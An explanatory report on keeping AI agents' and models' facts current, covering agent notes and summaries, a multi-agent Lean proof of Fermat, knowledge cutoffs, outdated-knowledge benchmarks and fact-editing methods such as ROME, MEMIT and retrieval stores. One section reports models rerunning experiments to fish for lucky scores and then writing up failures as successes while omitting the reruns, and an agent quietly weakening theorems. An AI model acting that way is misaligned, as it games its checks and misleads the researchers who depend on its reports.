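A model's own notes record what seemed important when it wrote them. In two-thirds of YC-Bench runs, the model wrote no notes about which clients to avoid, so it retained nothing from each failure beyond 20 turns. Notes also tend to omit when and where a fact was learned. A short note like "Norvik CEO: Ruiz" has no date or source, so the model can't tell later whether to trust it. The note will remain unchanged after the report of Osei's appointment arrives unless the model edits it.

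Summaries depend less on the model choosing what to record. When the context window fills up, software has a model condense the earlier steps and replaces them with the shorter version. This covers the whole run, including things that nobody thought to write down, but it loses detail. "A magazine profile from last autumn names Ruiz" can easily become "Ruiz runs Norvik", and if the original text has gone, no later step can recover the source or date. A summary of that summary will repeat the claim with even less to show where it came from. Summaries can also crowd out useful material. Albayaydh and colleagues report that in long programming sessions, agents wrote redundant summaries, reread files they had already processed and repeated calls that had failed, all of which left less room in the context window.

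Task files lose the least information. The model saves its plan, a list of finished suppliers and the full results of its queries outside the context window, and opens them when it needs them. In *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of such systems, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that lasting workspaces with files, logs and checks let agents track their progress and recover from failures. A saved database result can keep its date and exact wording. However, the model has to keep track of which files exist and open them at the right moment. Files of results also omit the reasons for the model's decisions. For example, the list may show that the model skipped supplier 17, but not that it did so because two companies share the name.

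All three aids also depend on the model acting on what it reads back, and this is where Sonnet and Grok failed.

### A proof that held together and a discovery that didn't

In August 2026, dozens of agents running an Anthropic model stayed consistent on a far larger job than any of these tests. They rewrote Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code, and that the final proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

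Without checks, a chain of that length would almost certainly have contained an error. Even if each theorem had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would have been about 5%. But when an agent writes a faulty proof, Lean rejects it and the agent has to try again, so the fault doesn't reach the theorems that depend on it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, agents also usually checked whether one another's statements were true before anyone tried to prove them, and they caught several false ones early.

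Even so, the first attempts failed. The agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, adds that they duplicated work. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller ones it depends on. An agent can use the graph to look up what others have proved and what is ready to work on. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* argues that the project succeeded because of the platform, not a better model.

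A later run complicates this apparent evidence for graphs. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me. They used an ordinary SQL database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. The second team had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first run, so the two runs aren't a fair comparison of a graph with SQL tables, but the second does show that a graph wasn't indispensable. Mathematics is also an easy case for any shared record, because a theorem proved on day 2 is still proved on day 11, whereas a company's chief executive may have changed.

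The research group Epoch AI set a second long job, which ended with reports that couldn't be accepted without checking. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for training language models, giving each 3,000 hours on specialised chips. Epoch AI judged success against a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Epoch AI allowed for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

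Both models wrote up their results as successes. When they couldn't make progress, they had rerun nearly identical experiments, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method does nothing and its scores vary at random, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" while working but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out.

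Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A search for contradictions might well have missed the problems, which appear only when the write-ups are compared with the record of what the models did. Researchers therefore had to check every result by hand.

### How much an outside checker explains

The two jobs differed in more than their checks, because the Fermat agents followed a known proof while Sol and Fable 5 had to come up with something new. That difference can't be the whole explanation, since two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed signs of having learned the human method in training and still didn't match it. Astra based its entry on part of that method without mentioning where it came from.

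Both jobs had a checker. Epoch AI's task had a noisy score, which a model could raise by trying again, but Lean rejects a false theorem no matter how many times a model tries to prove it. When assessing a check, it is therefore useful to ask whether a model can pass it without doing the job.

The agents in the failed first attempts at Fermat produced pieces that didn't add up to a proof, although their output supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. Lean could check whether a piece was correct, but without a shared record the agents couldn't tell which piece the project needed next. The outside checker probably explains most of the difference in whether the two teams' claims were true, but much less of why one team finished. Neither project tried the same job with and without a checker, so the exact shares are unknown.

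Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report from *Nature*, describes a Princeton University test in which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two new papers. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing for each. It ran hundreds of experiments, caught its own fabrications and didn't game its scores, but the papers' original authors rated its work 2 out of 6 in one case and 1 out of 6 in the other. It had settled on a hypothesis too early, failed to turn back when a method didn't work and reviewed its own drafts too leniently. It also kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. A test of consistency alone would reward this narrowing, because a model can avoid false claims by claiming almost nothing.

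Strict checkers can miss problems too. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), a researcher describes how an agent translating his theorems into computer-checked form added extra assumptions to some of them. A weakened theorem can still have a valid proof, so a person had to notice the change. In the Fermat project, people wrote the one-line statement of the goal, and a separate program confirmed that it matched the standard version. The checking program can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bug in Lean that let a bogus proof of the theorem through. Anthropic also had its agents' proof verified by two independent checkers.

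For the report on Norvik and its suppliers, software could check that the accounts add up, that all forty suppliers are included, and that pages 2 and 40 name the same chief executive. To find out whether that person still has the job, it would need a current record from outside the run, because a model that checks the name against its own weights may only be comparing one old fact with another.

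## Why facts stored in a model's weights go out of date

A model trained on text up to June 2026 may still name Ana Ruiz, with no sign of doubt, even though Norvik appointed Ben Osei in March. This happens because of how training stores facts.

### How repetition becomes an answer

During training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Software then adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually came next slightly more likely. After "Norvik's chief executive, Ana", the adjustment favours "Ruiz". One page has little effect, but thousands of such pages give the model a strong tendency to produce that name.

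A simplified calculation shows how strong. Suppose n_R pages name Ruiz as chief executive and n_O pages name Osei, and the model gives Ruiz a probability of p and Osei 1 − p. Training pushes p towards the value that minimises

penalty = −n_R log p − n_O log(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest when p = n_R ÷ (n_R + n_O), so the model learns to match the proportions in the text. If 3,000 pages name Ruiz and 200 name Osei, the model gives Ruiz a probability of about 94%. Models usually give the most likely answer, so a user would nearly always get Ruiz.

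Real models do better than this because they also use the surrounding words. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) studied six small models and found that changing only the year in a question could shift a model's preference from one office-holder to another. The weights can therefore hold both names, with some link between each name and that person's years in office.

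Training on each page about Norvik slightly changes many weights, which also help produce other names and facts. The weights therefore have no single entry reading "Norvik, chief executive, Ruiz" that someone could find and replace. If Osei succeeds Ruiz, training on new pages about him makes his name more likely without deleting hers.

### Why the older name has more text behind it

The figures of 3,000 and 200 assume 50 pages a month, with Ruiz in the job for five years and Osei for the four months from March to June 2026. At that rate, Osei would need five years to reach 3,000. The real imbalance may be smaller, because a new appointment gets a burst of news coverage and developers can give recent text more weight. But old pages stay online and people copy them. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that outdated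 pages in web archives and undetected duplicates can shift a model's knowledge towards earlier dates.

Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2, whose training text ends in September 2022, who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. The right answer, Luis Enrique, could not have been in that text because the club appointed him later. But the model named Thomas Tuchel, who had already left the club before the training text ended.

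### How old the knowledge is on release day

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four of its current models, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives March 2026. The date for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is 18 May 2026 according to a software directory, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. That date is plausible because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April for the previous model.

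| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | Just over 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 months |
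| Gemini 4 Argon | None found | 13 October 2026 | Unknown |

Where a company gives only a month, the gap is measured from the end of that month. The Claude release dates come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and from the model reports of Anthropic (2026). The date for Gemini 3.8 Flash is the date of its entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that model's general release. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon has since replaced Argon in the Gemini app. No stated cutoff was found for Neon either.

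The gap between a model's cutoff and the present grows for as long as people use the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026 for the model of that name and a retirement date no earlier than 9 June 2027. By then, the model's newest knowledge will be more than 16 months old.

A model's knowledge may also end earlier in some subjects than its stated cutoff date. Google DeepMind warns that the knowledge of Gemini 3.8 Flash may stop at January 2025 in some domains. If so, the gap between the model's knowledge and its release was 19 months in those domains instead of five.

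### Where a model's knowledge really ends

LLMLagBench estimates when a model's knowledge ends by asking it 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, or about seven for each week. Pęzik and colleagues picked the questions by hand from about 8,400 candidates, looking for answers that nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. A second model compares each answer with the correct one and scores it from 0 to 2. The scores should fall at the date when the tested model's knowledge ends.

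An algorithm called PELT finds the falls. It tries different ways of cutting the timeline into segments and keeps the one with the lowest cost. In its usual form for this kind of problem, that cost is

cost = Σ (score − average score of its segment)² + β × number of breaks

The first part favours segments in which the scores are similar. The second adds a fixed penalty, β, for each break, so that a short run of lucky answers doesn't count as one. A model can have one break, several or none.

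| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Breaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Grok-4's knowledge first dropped at its stated cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge dropped ten months before the cutoff its developer gave. After that drop, it refused only 32% of questions, so it often answered questions about events it knew little about. Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge declined in two stages. Its average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards.

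Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such double breaks come from separate phases of training. That may be right for some models, but 13 of the 35 they list, from nine companies, have a break in February 2023. All nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same month, so a shared cause seems more likely, such as harder questions from that point on or a change in the web text they all used. The second break in Claude Sonnet 4 is better evidence of a cutoff because it falls close to the stated date.

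Refusals also complicate the estimate. A developer may train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if its training text covers them. LLMLagBench then finds the date after which the model stops answering, which can be earlier than the end of that text.

In medicine, a model's knowledge may not end sharply at its training cutoff. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested models on clinical guidelines published between 2008 and 2026. Accuracy declined steadily as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues think newer guidelines appear less often in training text because other papers have had less time to cite them. If so, a guideline published a year before the cutoff is in the training data but may have had little effect on the weights.

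### Old answers and invented ones

When a model names the wrong chief executive, it may have named a former one or someone who never held the job. Elbadry and colleagues tried to distinguish these two errors. They took histories, with dates, of heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and used them to write 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts.

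They sorted wrong answers about facts that had changed since the cutoff into three groups. For a model with a cutoff of January 2026, the answer "Ruiz" would be obsolete, meaning that it was correct at the cutoff but is now out of date. The name of Ruiz's predecessor would be stale recall, because that person had already left by the cutoff. A name that matches nobody in Norvik's history would be confabulation, or invention, though this group may include a few real office-holders whom Wikidata doesn't list.

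The six models came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They had at most nine billion weights and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. As each model began its answer, the researchers recorded its hidden state, a long list of numbers h that the model computes on the way to its next word. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that turns those numbers into a score:

score = w · h + b

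One probe separated stale recall from confabulation with a score of 0.89 to 0.99, depending on the model. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference was therefore present inside the models, although their answers gave little sign of it.

Another probe predicted whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff, and scored 0.80 to 0.93. This sounds impossible, since the model can't have read about the change. Part of the explanation is that some posts change hands more often than others. Elbadry and colleagues compared the probe with a formula that ignores the model and uses only the post's history:

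chance of change = 1 − exp(−ρ × years since cutoff)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff. A post that changes hands every four years has ρ = 0.25, which gives a 39% chance of a change within two years. This formula scored 0.71 and the probe scored 0.91 on the same questions, so the probe picks up something besides turnover, though it is unclear what. The probe did better on facts that often appear with dates in a large public collection of training text (0.95) than on facts that seldom do (0.78).

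The result also held for kinds of fact absent from the probe's training data, at 0.82 on average. It is an open question whether it holds for models of today's size. Probes also require access to a model's hidden states, which ordinary users of closed models don't have.

### Knowing when a fact held

A model could know every current fact and still fail the second of the four Norvik tests, which is to name who ran the company in January 2026. Guan and colleagues tested this kind of recall with TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions. They collected successive versions of guidelines from the same medical organisations and used language models to find recommendations that had changed. The choices for each question are the current recommendation, the older one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

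The researchers first asked what the current guideline recommends. They then changed the year in the question to that of the older guideline, which made the older recommendation the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 37.7%. GPT-4.1's fell from 78.1% to 27.4%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four medical options. Across the models, accuracy on older guidelines was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones.

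This error is the reverse of Llama-2's mistake about Paris Saint-Germain, since here the newer fact seems to have displaced the older one. Both errors make sense if a model tends to give whichever answer has more support in its training text, and if its weights connect that answer only loosely to a date. Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget older recommendations during training. The questions may also explain some of the drop, because the researchers based everything except the year on the current guideline.

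In a further test, they asked five models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations for every year from 2000 to 2026. A model that dated the recommendations correctly would switch from the old one to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8% and the other three never. The test is strict, since each case requires 54 correct answers, and a model that got each one right 98% of the time would pass in only a third of cases. But random errors can't explain why, in 22% of cases, GPT-4.1 endorsed the new recommendation and rejected the old one for every year, including years before the new one existed.

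Retraining a model on newer text might therefore teach it Osei's name and lead it to say that he ran Norvik in January 2026 as well.

### Why a model may not look it up

A search tool helps only if the model uses it. "Draft a letter to Norvik's chief executive" requires the same name as "Who runs Norvik now?", but doesn't hint that the answer may have changed. Pęzik and colleagues found a more serious case when they asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. The model relied on outdated and less protective American thresholds. It didn't mention that 15 µg/dL had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, or that its information might be old.

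A model can't reliably detect that a question falls after its training cutoff, because it often gets the cutoff wrong. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, the date OpenAI stated for the much older GPT-3.5. It may have been repeating statements about GPT-3.5 from its training text.

A model's uncertainty is also a poor signal for when to search. In tests by Elbadry and colleagues, flagging the most uncertain answers missed 55% of stale recalls. In 31% of stale recalls, the model was more certain than it was for a typical correct answer. This would make sense if certainty comes largely from repetition, since thousands of pages gave the old name when it was still correct.

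Elbadry and colleagues also simulated a system that could check only a fifth of its answers. Choosing which answers to check by the model's uncertainty caught 45% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% using the turnover formula and 63% using the probe. The formula can be used without access to the model and requires only a record of when each post changed hands.

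## Updating the weights, or keeping facts out of them

A system that checks a fifth of its answers relies on its weights for the rest, and those weights still contain Ana Ruiz's name. Developers can change the weights so that the model names Ben Osei instead, or they can train a model from the start to look such names up, so that its weights hold as few of them as possible.

### Training on new text

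The most direct update is to continue training, with the same procedure, on pages published since the cutoff. The original text covered Norvik's head office as well as its chief executive, so if training on one page disturbed the address, training on another could restore it. The new text is mostly news. If it never mentions the head office, the weights that produce the address can drift while the model learns about Osei, and nothing corrects them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing in older pages, but training on those pages again takes more compute.

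A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), limits how much can change. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, or adapter:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is a d × d matrix of weights, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 4, the adapter has 32,768 numbers and W has 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the old model, but while the adapter is in place, it affects every answer that depends on W, including answers about other companies.

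In *Mixture-of-Memories*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) continued training two models on a 2021 copy of Wikipedia and then tested them on five question-answering tests. With full training, Mistral-7B improved from 29.3 to 34.1 on one test but fell from 20.6 to 12.2 on another, and its average dropped from 32.1 to 30.5. Mistral's average hardly changed with LoRA, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell more with LoRA (3.3 points) than with full training (0.5). Both models had probably seen most of Wikipedia before, so these results are better evidence about damage than about learning new facts.

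The damage also depends on the training method. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) tested a LoRA adapter on the same Mistral model and found small gains on average and almost no losses.

### Editing one fact with ROME

Knowledge editing tries to update a single fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME relies on a simple picture of how a layer of the model works. Part of each layer multiplies a list of numbers k by a matrix of weights W to get another list, v = Wk. ROME treats W as a table in which the key k stands for a subject, such as Norvik, and the value v carries what the model has learned about it. Unlike the rows of an ordinary table, these key-value pairs all share the same weights.

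To find the right layer, the researchers gave a model 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as one about the location of the Space Needle. They scrambled the subject's name inside the model, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring one in a middle layer, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 of those points.

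An edit takes three steps. For Norvik, the software would first compute k by averaging the keys that the model produces for "Norvik" after about 50 random openings. It would then search for a value v that makes "Ben Osei" the likely continuation of "The chief executive of Norvik is" and barely changes how the model continues "Norvik is a". Finally, it would change W so that k leads to v:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

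Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W and W′ | The weights before and after the edit |
| k | The key for Norvik |
| Wk | The value the layer gives now, which leads to Ruiz |
| v | The new value, which leads to Osei |
| C | A summary of the keys the layer normally receives, C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys; estimated from Wikipedia text |
| Λ | The gap between the new value and the old one, divided by a number that makes the edit exact |
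| ᵀ and ⁻¹ | The transpose and the inverse of a matrix |

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, so the layer now returns the new value exactly. Many other matrices would also do this, but W′ changes the values of the keys already stored the least, measured by squared error.

Least disturbance is not zero disturbance. Let q be the key for another company. The edit changes that company's value by

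(v − Wk) × s, where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq ÷ (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

If the two keys have nothing in common by this measure, s is 0 and the edit doesn't change the other company's value. If s is 0.02, that value moves by 2% of the change made for Norvik, which probably won't alter any answer. But 500 edits of similar size in unrelated directions would together move it by about 45% of a full edit (0.02 × √500).

Meng and colleagues report that after a single edit with ROME, the model produced the edited statement correctly 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before. Ordinary training on the one new statement did about as well, at 99.6%, so getting the model to repeat a new fact is the easy part of editing.

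### Thousands of edits in one batch

A company that wants to update a model will have thousands of facts to change. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to this case with a method called MEMIT. It computes one change to the weights for the whole batch:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, and R holds the differences between the values the layer should return for those keys and the values it returns now. C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME, multiplied by a number (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. ROME fits the new fact exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the total error over old and new facts together, so it can fit a new fact less accurately to preserve the old ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in the model GPT-J, so that no single layer changes much.

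The researchers made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with each method. The table's last column gives accuracy on unrelated facts, which the edits should not have changed.

| Method | Edited fact | Edited fact, reworded | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT, one batch | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

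ROME's edits damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer questions about unrelated facts. MEMIT passed two of the four Norvik tests on most questions, giving the current answer and leaving unrelated facts intact. Neither method keeps Ruiz as the answer for January 2026 or records where Osei's name came from.

### Linked facts that stay behind

If Osei now runs Norvik, other answers should change too. Cohen and colleagues called these consequences ripple effects and built a test for them in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The test has six types of question, shown here with examples from the Norvik case.

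| Type | Question after the edit | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which company does Ben Osei run? | The answer becomes Norvik |
| Compositionality I | Where was Norvik's chief executive born? | The answer becomes Osei's birthplace |
| Compositionality II | Who runs the company that owns the Harbour Street plant? | The answer becomes Osei, if Norvik owns it |
| Subject aliasing | Who runs Norvik plc? | The answer becomes Osei |
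| Preservation | Who else sits on Norvik's board? | Adding Osei leaves the other members in place |
| Relation specificity | Where is Norvik's head office? | The answer stays the same |

The leading editing methods often failed to update facts linked to the edited one. The best results came from a simple method that puts the new fact in the context window and leaves the weights unchanged.

ROME's design suggests why. It attaches a new value to the key for "Norvik", but a question that begins with "Ben Osei" produces a different key, and nothing in the formula connects the two. Cohen and colleagues' compositionality questions need two steps. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on these questions, and that edited models do even worse as the number of steps rises to three or four. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead calls logical generalisation the hardest type, and tries to use logical rules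 to extend each edit to linked facts. That could help with "Which company does Ben Osei run?", but someone has to supply or find a rule for every kind of consequence.

### Half a million updates

MEMIT made its 10,000 edits in one batch, but keeping up with the news would take repeated edits over months. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) examines repeated edits to GPT-J. With ROME, every edit succeeded until the model suddenly broke down. MEMIT lasted longer, but some of its edits failed and the model's recall of unrelated facts steadily worsened. An engineer could avoid the long sequence by keeping a list of every changed fact and applying the whole list to the original model each time. But that list would be an external store, which the model could read without being edited.

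In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built WikiBigEdit, the largest test of repeated updates, from changes to the Wikidata graph between February and July 2024. They compared successive copies of the graph, picked out new and altered triples, and had a language model turn them into 506,035 question-answer pairs, which are presented in eight successive batches. Before any update, the models got about 82% of the questions wrong.

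After each batch, the researchers asked the questions again in the original wording, in new wording and in the voice of a character such as a pirate. They also asked about similar facts that should not have changed, and asked two-step questions that combined two updates. For example, one update might be that the podcast is named after the iPod, and another that Apple makes the iPod. The question would then be who makes the product that the podcast is named after.

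ROME and MEMIT ruined the model within the first few hundred updates. WISE, a newer method that stores its edits in separate copies of some weights, avoided a collapse, but within 10,000 updates the model's accuracy had fallen back to its unedited level.

LoRA training did better than all of these. It worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, but then accuracy declined, eventually to its original level or below. Merging, which means averaging each new adapter with the previous one, prevented most of that decline. Merged adapters learned more slowly at first but forgot little, and training on new batches sometimes improved answers about earlier ones.

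Retrieval beat every method that changed the weights. The researchers stored each question with its answer, and the software fetched the two most similar entries when the model had to answer a question. Accuracy on the original wording was almost perfect, nearly three times that of the editing methods. This overstates how well retrieval works, because the store contained the exact question being asked. Accuracy was 78.6% on reworded questions and 66.2% on questions asked in character, which are fairer tests. Fetching the entries at most doubled the time per answer.

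Retrieval also failed on two-step questions, with accuracy close to that of the models before any update. The question doesn't name the middle item, here the iPod, so the search found both facts in only 10% of cases. Even when the models had both facts, they seldom combined them. All the models were small, with seven or eight billion weights, and were released in 2023 and 2024. A current model would probably make better use of the two facts if it had them.

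WikiBigEdit also mixes corrections to outdated answers with facts that were simply missing from Wikidata. A few of its questions fill gaps about people who died centuries ago, such as who supervised Omar Khayyám's studies. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method absorbs facts in bulk, not only how well it corrects outdated ones.

### Adapters for single subjects

Much of the recent work leaves the original weights fixed and puts new knowledge in separate parts that engineers can attach or remove. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of these designs. In one, a second network converts a document into a LoRA adapter in a single pass.

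A separate adapter for each subject would suit the Norvik case, because replacing Norvik's adapter could not damage anyone else's. Pulici, Chu and colleagues tried this with a graph of films in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026). They wrote the triples about each of 150 films as plain sentences, trained one adapter per film, and then asked questions that were not in the training data. On facts with one right answer, such as the director, accuracy rose from 0.7% to 25.0%. An adapter for the wrong film made no difference, so the knowledge was in the film's own adapter.

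A score of 25% is low for facts that the software had just written into the adapter. The same small model could read the answers when it had the sentences in its context window. The design also needs a way to pick the adapter. Pulici and colleagues removed the right one and searched for a substitute by similarity, but the substitutes didn't help, because they covered related films and didn't contain the answers about the film in question. A lookup by title would find the right adapter for most questions. A question that involves several films needs several adapters at once, and combining them remains an open problem.

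### Models trained to look facts up

All these methods add facts to a model that has already memorised older ones. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried instead to prevent this memorisation. Their design is now known as the limited memory language model, or LMLM.

GPT-4o first marked the specific facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model trained on these examples then marked the facts in a Wikipedia collection of about three billion tokens, which yielded 54.6 million triples for a database. In the resulting training text, a database lookup preceded each fact. For example, a sentence about Norvik would contain a query for (Norvik, chief executive), then the returned value "Ana Ruiz", and then the rest of the sentence.

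Training normally penalises a model for every piece of text it fails to predict. Zhao and colleagues left the returned values out of that penalty:

penalty = −Σ log p(piece of text | everything before it), summed over all pieces except returned values

The model gains nothing by memorising "Ana Ruiz", but it learns to write the query and use the result. When it later answers a question, it writes a query, and software finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value into the text.

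Somebody can update the chief executive by changing one database entry, or delete a fact by removing its entry, without training the model. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on a set of 200 invented authors by removing the entries for 5% of the material. A statistical test could not distinguish the result from a model that had never seen those facts, and the model's other abilities were unharmed. They did not run a similar test on changed facts.

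Accuracy rose as well. In short biographies written by a model with 382 million weights, 31.9% of the claims were correct, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and training and 34.0% for Llama 2, which has seven billion weights. When completing sentences with a missing fact, the small model was right 58.1% of the time and the ordinary model 52.0%. The two small models did equally well on general tests of language understanding.

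The model still completed 38.5% of the sentences with the database switched off. Some of those answers may be guesses from context, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge remains in the weights. The model might therefore still produce Ruiz's name if a lookup for Norvik failed. The database also has no dates, so changing its entry to Osei would erase the answer for January 2026 unless the design recorded the period when each fact was true.

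An LMLM's database is close to a knowledge graph because it consists of triples. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dropped the triples in the next version, *Co-LMLM*, arguing that many facts don't fit the form of subject, relation and object, and that small differences in wording can make a written query fail. In their design, the model searches with its hidden state and retrieves a short passage of ordinary text with a link to its source document. People can still read and edit the entries, but not the queries.

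At the same model sizes, this version predicted text better and stated more facts correctly than the version with triples. A model with 360 million weights roughly matched GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small model had a huge database to consult and the large ones apparently had none, so the scores show the benefit of lookup, not overall ability. The comparison with triples doesn't show that they are a bad format, because the new store also held more facts from the same Wikipedia text, about 240 million entries instead of 145 million. It does show that facts can be moved out of the weights without storing them in a graph.

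An LMLM has to be trained from scratch, and the largest in these experiments had fewer than 400 million weights. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works at the size of the models people use every day.

### An explicit store beside a finished model

Mixture-of-Memories, or MoM, adds a store of facts to an existing model. Lu and colleagues keep the model fixed and attach two trained memories, which help with knowledge that rarely changes. New facts go into a separate list of questions and answers. When a user asks something, the software finds the closest stored question, and a small formula called a gate estimates whether the stored answer is right. The probability of each next piece of text is then

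p = (1 − α) × p(model and trained memories) + α × p(stored answer)

with α = 0.8 if the gate accepts the stored answer and 0 if it doesn't. Because 0.8 is more than half, an accepted answer always wins, and the system copies it word for word.

To test updates, Lu and colleagues picked 200 questions that a model got wrong and 200 that it got right, then wrote the correct answers to the first group into an empty list. Accuracy on the first group rose from 0.5% to 100% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.5% to 99.5% for Mistral-7B. Of the two models' 400 answers that should have stayed the same, one changed. Llama gave the release date of *Call Me by Your Name* as "May 11, 2018" instead of 2017.

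This is the cleanest update of any method so far, but the test was easy because it used the exact questions that had been stored. It doesn't show whether a request like "Draft a letter to Norvik's chief executive" would bring up the entry for "Who runs Norvik?". The system also uses only one stored fact per question, and Lu and colleagues expect more wrong matches as the list grows.

In another experiment, they replaced the gate with a trained component that weighted the list alongside the model and the two memories. The list then added only about one point to the scores, compared with about eight when it had its own gate. The list had been empty or nearly empty while the component was being trained, so the component had learned to ignore it. A store can hold the right answer and still have little effect if the model wasn't trained to use it.

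### Moving retrieved knowledge back into weights

ResMem, the system that Han and colleagues propose, goes the other way. It uses retrieval during training so that the finished system can do without it. A fixed model reads a passage of Wikipedia together with related passages that a search has found, and software records its predictions. The same model then reads the passage without that help, and a separate memory of about 1.5 billion weights learns to supply the difference:

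final scores = model's scores + γ × memory's correction

The scores determine how likely each next word is, and γ sets the strength of the correction. When the model already predicts the right word, the memory has almost nothing to learn, so it is less likely to spoil correct answers.

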